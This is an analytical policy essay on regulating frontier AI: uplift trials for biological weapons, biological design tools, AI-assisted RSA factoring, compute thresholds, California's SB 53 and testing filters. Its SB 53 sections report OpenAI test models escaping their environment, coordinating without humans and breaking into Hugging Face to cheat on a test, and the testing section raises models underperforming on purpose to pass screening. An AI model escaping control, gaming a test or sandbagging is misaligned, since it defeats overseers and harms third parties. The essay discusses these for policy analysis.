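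The two studies differ mainly in the work they asked people to do. Handling cells takes practice that text can't easily supply, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) complicate this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the transcripts. They found that only 29 of the 77 people with chatbots had chosen materials and a method that could have worked for one of the core tasks. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Many of the others had followed bad advice on a step they could have done entirely on a computer. Models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models would do for a novice.

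Even with a perfect trial, a regulator has to choose a baseline. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models makes success 1.4 times as likely as the last. A company that compared each model with its predecessor would report a modest gain every time, but by the fifth model about 27% of novices would succeed. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by comparing harm with what people could do in 2021. That baseline is right for judging total risk, but a regulator deciding whether to block one model also needs to know what people could do with the models already available.

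### Biological design tools

Neither study included biological design tools, which are models that predict or design molecules such as proteins and DNA. Like AlphaFold, they take much less computation to train than a leading chatbot. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of its protein model ESM3, announced in 2024, with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's.

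The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The formula used for language models gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ training operations (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹²). This figure is approximate because Evo 2's design differs somewhat from a typical language model's, but the true number would have to be more than four times as high to reach the EU's threshold.

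Both tools exceed the European Commission's lower threshold of 10²³ operations, but they produce sequences instead of language, so, like the chess program, they probably don't count as general-purpose models. The AI Act also exempts models built and released solely for scientific research. President Biden's 2023 order would have covered both tools under its separate threshold for biological models, but the order is no longer in force.

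A lower compute threshold for biology would restore some coverage, but it would miss small tools such as AlphaFold and include large ones with no dangerous use. In *AI and biosecurity* (Science, 2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed focusing on models that either used a very large amount of computation or were trained on especially sensitive biological data. The data criterion suits narrow tools better than compute alone, because what a specialised model can do depends heavily on its training data.

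Some developers already limit the data they train on. EvolutionaryScale removed sequences from certain viruses and toxins before training the version of ESM3 that anyone can download. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2. These exclusions matter little to most researchers, but they make the tools less useful to people with good reasons to study those viruses. They also don't fully protect an open-weight model, because someone else can train it on more data later. Black and colleagues (2025) reported that further training restored some of the ability missing from Evo 2. Limiting the original training data therefore works best if the most sensitive data is also hard to get.

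Measuring uplift from design tools requires a different baseline. A novice may be unable to interpret a tool's output or do the laboratory work that follows, while a trained scientist may benefit a great deal. The fair comparison is between scientists with the new tool and equally skilled scientists with older ones. A trial of novices could find no uplift from a tool that substantially extended what specialists could do. A trial of only specialists could also miss uplift to novices, if a chatbot can explain and run the tool well for people who couldn't use it alone.

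Controls on DNA synthesis avoid most of these questions. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences and check the customer, whoever or whatever designed the sequence. The screening still has to keep up with AI design tools. Wittmann and colleagues reported in Science in 2025 that screening programs had missed many proteins that AI had redesigned, and that updated programs caught most of them.

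### Where the capability sits

Design tools and chatbots each supply part of an ability, and it can be hard to say which part matters, as the factoring records of September 2026 show. RSA encryption relies on the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product. The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits from 2020 until September 3, when Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored one of 862 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits with Claude on September 19.

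Neither record needed a new mathematical method. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language news item, Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. AI agents called Devin helped move the heaviest calculations to graphics processors (GPUs), tune the settings and organise the work. The job took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and Lu estimated that the new code cut the cost of the main step about tenfold. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Weis's agents also adapted existing software, and ran it on idle machines. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out at about 1,100 GPUs running continuously.

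The ability to factor an 896-bit number depended on an algorithm, a program, an agent to improve the program, a lot of chips and a person who wanted the answer. Even the best model would have failed without the chips, but skilled engineers could probably have done the agent's work more slowly. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, expected the 862-bit number to take about three times as much computation as that record and called Lu's feat "certainly feasible" (Hall, 2026, *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*). AI seems to have sped up and cut the cost of something people could already do.

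Once an agent has finished improving the program, anybody with a copy and enough chips could factor another number of the same size without using AI. A rule on Claude or Devin would apply while the agent was writing the code, but would not cover anyone who ran it afterwards. A training-compute threshold would not count the 30 GPU-years either, because Weis used them to run a program, not to train a model.

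The result also doesn't show how it was produced. Anyone can check Lu's answer by dividing one number by another, whether or not AI was used to find it. Hall's article, published the day after Lu announced the answer, said Lu had apparently not used AI. Lu's account of the Devin agents came out five days later. A rule that applied only to factoring with AI would have depended on what Lu chose to disclose.

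The dangerous act is reading somebody else's messages with a factored key, which is illegal however the key was factored. Ivezic reported Weis's warning that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now factor 1,024-bit keys, while the 2,048-bit keys in common use remained out of reach. The practical protection is to replace short keys, which works against people, programs and AI alike.

Chips would matter less if someone found a better factoring algorithm. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported speculation in late November that a frontier laboratory had found one. Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented. An algorithm can fit in a short paper, so if one made factoring easy, anyone who read the paper would have the capability, and rules about models could not remove it.

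### Equal treatment for people and machines

Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician who represented Stephen Thaler in the copyright case, argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should not discriminate between people and AI when they do the same task. Abbott calls this principle AI legal neutrality. Its aim is to make people better off, and Abbott does not claim that machines deserve rights.

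Tax is the clearest example. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $3,060 for a cashier who earns $40,000. A machine that costs $42,000 a year is cheaper than the cashier only because of that tax. The employer may then automate the job even if the machine is no better at it. A neutral law would tax the two options alike and let the employer choose based on cost and quality.

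Abbott applies the same idea to accidents. Courts usually judge a worker's mistake under negligence law but may hold a machine's maker strictly liable for a defect, so a company could be worse off for replacing a careless worker with a safer machine. Abbott would therefore judge the machine's act by the negligence standard if its maker can show it is safer than a reasonable person. In the case of the deleted records, a court would consider whether a competent bookkeeper could have mistaken seven years of files for duplicates. The client wouldn't have to prove what was wrong with the agent's design, and the agent's maker would pay.

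Once machines are generally safer than people at a task and practical to use, Abbott would hold people to the standard of a "reasonable robot." A driver who hit a cyclist could be negligent if a self-driving car would have stopped, even if no human could have reacted in time. People could keep driving, but they would pay for accidents that a machine would have avoided.

Courts already raise standards when better tools appear. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. Abbott's proposal goes further, since buying a radio is easier than giving up driving. Courts applying it would also have to judge machines that make unusual mistakes. A car with half as many crashes as human drivers might still hit a pedestrian whom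 any driver would have seen. Courts would excuse the car if they judged it by its average record, but not if they judged it by that one accident.

The case for neutrality is strong when only the cause of a harm differs, as with the hospital's stolen files. Arguments for treating AI differently usually rest on its cost, its speed, how easily it can be copied and its lack of fear of punishment.

Cost and speed matter even when a person could do the same work. Epoch cites a claim by Palo Alto Networks that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. A thief who had to pay a consultant for a year might not bother with a small hospital, but might attack hundreds if the same work were cheap. A company can also run a thousand copies of a model, which it can't do with a consultant, and those copies share the same faults. If one loan officer is prejudiced, the applicant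 can try another bank, but that may not help if both banks use the same model.

Conventional software is also cheap, fast and easy to copy, so these reasons support a rule about scale more than a rule about AI. A law could set conditions for anyone who probes more than a certain number of other people's computers in a day, whether they use a frontier model, an old scanner or hired hackers. The use of AI would matter only where nobody could measure the scale directly.

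A better reason for a special rule is that punishment can't deter an AI agent. A consultant who finds a way into the hospital's files may be held back by conscience, or by fear of losing a career or going to prison. A scanner has none of these restraints, but it does only what its programmers specified. An AI agent chooses its own steps and has nothing to lose. Punishing the people who run it will make them more careful, but it won't deter the agent when it finds an unexpected way into someone else's network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

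Holding people and AI systems to the same result may therefore require different precautions. A hospital that hires a consultant can rely on a contract, references and the criminal law to keep the work within agreed limits. If it gives the same job to an AI agent, it needs technical limits on what the agent can access, a record of its actions and a named person who can stop it.

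## How each kind of rule ages as AI improves

A 20-mile-an-hour limit outside a school fits its purpose about as well now as it did 40 years ago, because children still run into the road and cars still take time to stop. AI changes much faster than traffic. A legislature can choose a computing threshold that fits well on the day it votes, but a few years later developers may get the same capability from a tenth of the computing.

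### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

Suppose the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ. That figure reaches 10²⁵, the EU's threshold, when gᵗ = 10, so the time it takes in years is

t = log 10 ÷ log g

If g is 3, the tenfold fall takes 2.1 years. If g is 10, it takes one year.

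*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of g. It compared more than 200 results on standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. At that rate, g is about 2.8 and the tenfold fall takes about 2.2 years. The paper's plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, which puts the tenfold fall between 1.4 and 3.9 years.

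DeepSeek's V3 gives a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. V3, released 21 months later, was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ and outscored GPT-4 on most standard tests, which implies a g of about 2.9. The true g is probably somewhat higher, since V3 was the better model. Ho and colleagues' data also end before developers began using reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to reason, so a regulator who wants a margin of safety should plan for a g above 3. Distillation can produce the whole tenfold drop in one step.

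A threshold also covers more models over time because computing gets cheaper. An H100 chip running at half its top speed takes about 56 million hours to do 10²⁶ operations. If renting one costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size costs $112 million, which only a few companies can afford. If the price of an operation halves every two years, the same run costs $28 million four years later, and a bank or a carmaker might pay for it.

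A fixed threshold therefore misses small models that have caught up with older large ones. It also covers large models from companies far behind the frontier, though this is less clearly a mistake. A model trained competently with 10²⁶ operations in 2030 should be far more capable than one trained with 10²⁶ in 2025. If the 2025 model was dangerous enough to regulate, the 2030 model probably is too, even if many companies have one and it is far behind the frontier, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

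### Forecasts and counts

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

About 20 models were above the EU's threshold at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. That growth of about 50% in half a year is faster than Kumar and Manning forecast. From 30 models, the count would have to grow by an average of 42% a year to reach the bottom of their range and 94% a year to reach the top. Some of the apparent growth may come from differences in how people counted, since leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

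The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that the first model to pass the 10²⁶ threshold was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. It also cites Epoch's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures gives about 56 by 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts extend the same recent trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

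One of those trends may already have changed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If leading companies are getting better models without much larger training runs, fewer models will pass the threshold than forecast, and some of the most capable will stay below it.

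McCandlish said "most" without identifying the exceptions, which may be the strongest models. The statement covers only released models, so it excludes any that Anthropic kept for its own use, including any large teacher model whose outputs trained a smaller one. A total also depends on the counting method.

The statement still matters for SB 53, which attaches some duties to the company and others to each "frontier model". Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has begun one training run above the threshold. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a Claude model below the threshold, and an accident involving only that model wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but the law wouldn't require another company to do so for a model below the threshold.

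### Hugging Face and the missing report

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly to get information for cheating on the test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Copies of the models had coordinated through message boards without human involvement. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

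SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months, and it didn't require a report. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
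- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The third category describes the event best, but as National Law Review explains, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The event is too small for the second category. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

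Only the fourth category arguably applies. The models got past OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. A state lawyer could have argued that the escape was deceptive and that it showed a higher risk of catastrophe. But California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

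The definition of a reportable incident was therefore enough to keep the attack outside the law, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. This would have been true however much compute the models had used. The state did not cite the compute threshold as a reason. The threshold could also have excluded the attack if either model had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, since every category of incident requires a frontier model.

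This result is odd given the law's stated purpose. The findings in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) say that prompt incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". Two models breaking out of a test and into another company's network is a plain example of such capabilities. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and a duty to report only after an injury produces that evidence late. Voluntary disclosure was a poor substitute if, as California's suit alleges, OpenAI didn't make most such incidents public.

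SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. The attack fits that wording much better. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks California should have kept the original. Wiener has a strong case on incident reporting, but SB 1047 also had a compute threshold, plus a cost threshold, so it would not have covered the attack either if the models were small enough.

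### OpenAI's amendments and California's review

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and protect them better throughout development. Constantin quotes the company's narrow description of the conduct it had in mind, in which a model gets past a third party's security controls and compromises that party's confidential information.

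That wording covers the Hugging Face incident, but the word "and" means an incident counts only if it also compromises confidential information. An agent could knock a hospital's website offline, or take over a university's computers to run its own calculations, without doing that. If lawmakers write a definition to fit one accident, it will probably miss later accidents that cause different kinds of harm.

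Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought the extra costs could burden OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI, which already has the systems to absorb them. OpenAI said its own tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Whether competitors would be hit harder depends on which companies the new duties cover. Nearly every company covered could afford them if they applied only above $500 million in revenue, but a start-up with one large model would also have to pay if they applied to every developer above 10²⁶ operations.

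The state published its own review on November 18. The Government Operations Agency produced it, consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. Under these, the state would write baseline standards, independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment, and companies would report more kinds of incident. The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

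The review recommends treating companies that spend heavily on AI research as large frontier developers, whatever their revenue, according to a comment by AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Kestrel, the start-up that spends far more on research than it earns, would then have to publish a safety plan while its revenue was still low. But if the compute test stays in place, the change would not extend the rules to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

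The official summary also says "all AI companies must follow" the baseline standards. Read literally, this would cover a two-person firm selling a chatbot for dentists. A light standard could work that broadly, but independent testing at every stage of development could not. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the incident-reporting proposals close to what he would have recommended. The proposals are still only recommendations, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will take standards, verification, fuller incident reporting and shutdown powers to the legislature in January.

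### How the other triggers age

Rules that depend on cost go out of date faster than rules that depend on compute, because better methods reduce both the compute and the cost needed for a given capability, while cheaper chips reduce the cost further. If g is 3 and the price of an operation halves every two years, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $24 million to match after one year and less than $6 million after two. SB 1047 would have relied partly on a $100 million test. New York's RAISE Act also had one until amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's wording, as the Center for Data Innovation reports. The same amendments dropped the Act's coverage of distilled models, one of the few attempts in American law to regulate them.

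Thresholds based on a company's whole budget last longer, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier spends whatever it saves on the next model. Revenue is a worse measure because it comes late. Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 and had nothing to sell. SB 53's revenue test would treat such a company as small, whatever it trained. The revenue figure was also imprecise. Legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million while considering SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis.

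Capability descriptions hold up better than numerical thresholds. A threshold for models that help a novice make a known weapon means the same thing whether the model was trained with 10²⁶ operations or 10²⁴. But the tests for a capability can become too easy, as ExploitBench did when Astra got a perfect score, and each new release puts pressure on the company to finish the paperwork in time. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September 2026 allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. If the group is right, OpenAI broke SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own published plans. Even when outsiders notice that an assessment is missing, they can't tell what it would have found.

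Falling training costs hardly affect rules on use, since ranking job applicants is the same activity whatever does the ranking. These rules go out of date when AI makes a new use practical. In January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. The EU AI Act's list of banned uses had applied for 11 months and didn't mention this. Other laws covered some of it, including criminal law on images of child abuse, but the Act's bans on such images were not due to take effect until December 2, 2026.

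Conduct rules need the least rewriting, because the definition of an offence like fraud doesn't change as AI improves, but their enforcement can fall behind. Congress passed its law against ticket bots in 2016, and the Federal Trade Commission brought the first cases under it in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. The law's wording was adequate, but software had made the offence easy to commit thousands of times, and the agency still had to investigate one broker at a time.

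Some conduct rules also assume a human state of mind. US computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face. SB 53 addresses this problem by defining catastrophic risk to include acts by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them. Older laws rarely contain such a clause, which may be one reason California sued over unfair business practices and public nuisance.

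### Which way to move the number

Before updating a compute threshold, lawmakers have to decide what they want it to track. The threshold has to fall as training gets more efficient if it is meant to keep covering a fixed capability, but it has to rise as the largest training runs grow if it is meant to keep covering only the leading models. Epoch has estimated that growth at four to five times a year. The table starts both thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, with g at 3 and the largest runs growing fourfold a year.

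| Years from now | Threshold that tracks a fixed capability | Threshold that tracks the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

After two years, the two differ by a factor of 144. If growth in the largest runs has slowed, as McCandlish's statement suggests, the right-hand column rises more slowly, but the left-hand column still falls.

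David Sacks, who complains that 10²⁵ is no longer the frontier, assumes that the law should track the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation also wants the definition to cover a small number of models, and it suggests that Congress have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write one based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. But a capability that was rare in 2026 may be common in 2029, so a definition that consistently tracked dangerous capabilities would sometimes have to cover hundreds of models.

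A law meant to stop novices from making known weapons should generally use a threshold that falls over time, because the weapons don't get less deadly when more models can help make them. A law meant to address dangers nobody has seen yet, such as a model that can automate AI research, should use one that rises. Most frontier AI laws have both aims but set only one threshold.

### Four ways to update a rule

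The simplest method is a scheduled review. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invites public comment on SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must recommend changes every year but can't make them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly analysis, so each change needs a new statute. If a review and a bill together take 18 months, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in that time by a factor of five if g is 3 and by a factor of 32 if g is 10. LawAI had advised California that any threshold will become obsolete and that easy updating should be a core part of the design.

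The EU chose a quicker method. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the legislature has given it. It can do so in response to developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change within three months, or six if either asks for more time. But regulators who can act quickly don't always do so, as the slow response to Nvidia's A800 showed.

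A threshold can also move automatically if the law defines it relative to the frontier. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, while the fixed thresholds would cover more each year. Regulators could plan their staffing around that steady number.

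A threshold that rises with the largest training run can drop a model whose abilities haven't changed. If the largest run uses 10²⁷ operations, the rule covers a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but it stops covering that model once somebody trains another with 4 × 10²⁷. A developer also can't be sure whether it is covered without knowing how much compute its competitors have used, which they keep secret. A regulator would have to collect the figures from every developer that might have the largest run and publish the result.

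Ranking companies avoids some of this. In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can spend on recursive self-improvement. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Quarterly changes would keep up even if efficiency improved tenfold a year (g = 10), since it would improve by a factor of only 1.8 between changes. But the sixth-fastest laboratory would have no cap, however close it was to the fifth, and could choose to stay sixth to avoid one.

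Official designation, the European Commission's power to name a model directly, has no numerical threshold to update, but it works only for models that officials know about. The two models that broke into Hugging Face were still inside OpenAI's test environment, so a regulator relying on designation would have learned of them from the news.

### Filters that lead to tests

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, like Heim and Koessler, treats training compute as an initial filter. An outdated filter is acceptable if the tests that follow it are cheap enough to run.

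Suppose a broad filter selects 60 new models a year for testing. A short round of tests costs $20,000 per model, and a full round, with experts and trials on people, costs $500,000. Fully testing all 60 would cost $30 million. Giving all 60 the short tests, and the full tests only to the ten with worrying results, would cost $6.2 million. The filter can then be far too broad without doing much harm, since the short tests cost the developer of a harmless model $20,000 and take perhaps a week.

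The filter should cover any system that meets at least one of several criteria, so that a developer can't escape it by staying below a single threshold. The criteria could include training compute above 10²⁵ operations, heavy research spending, a large number of users, or descent from a model that has already failed a test. The last criterion would cover distilled models and fine-tuned copies that a compute threshold would miss.

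A lower filter also takes longer to become outdated. If a regulator is worried about models as capable as those trained with 10²⁶ operations today and sets the filter at 10²⁵, the formula for t gives a margin of 2.1 years when g is 3 and one year when g is 10. In the second case, a yearly review is barely frequent enough, and a review that takes 18 months to become law is too slow.

The tests need renewing too. Once every new model passes the short round's hardest questions, every model goes on to the full round and the cost returns to $30 million. If models can underperform on purpose, they could all fail the short round and never reach the full one. Some models should therefore go to full testing at random, whatever their scores, so that the regulator can find out how often the short tests are wrong.

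SB 53 has a filter but leaves the tests to the companies it covers. The November review would add outside testing by independent verification organisations, private assessors for which California passed a framework in 2026. Bullock points out that the review leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays these assessors. If developers do both, an assessor that sends too many models to full testing may not be hired again.
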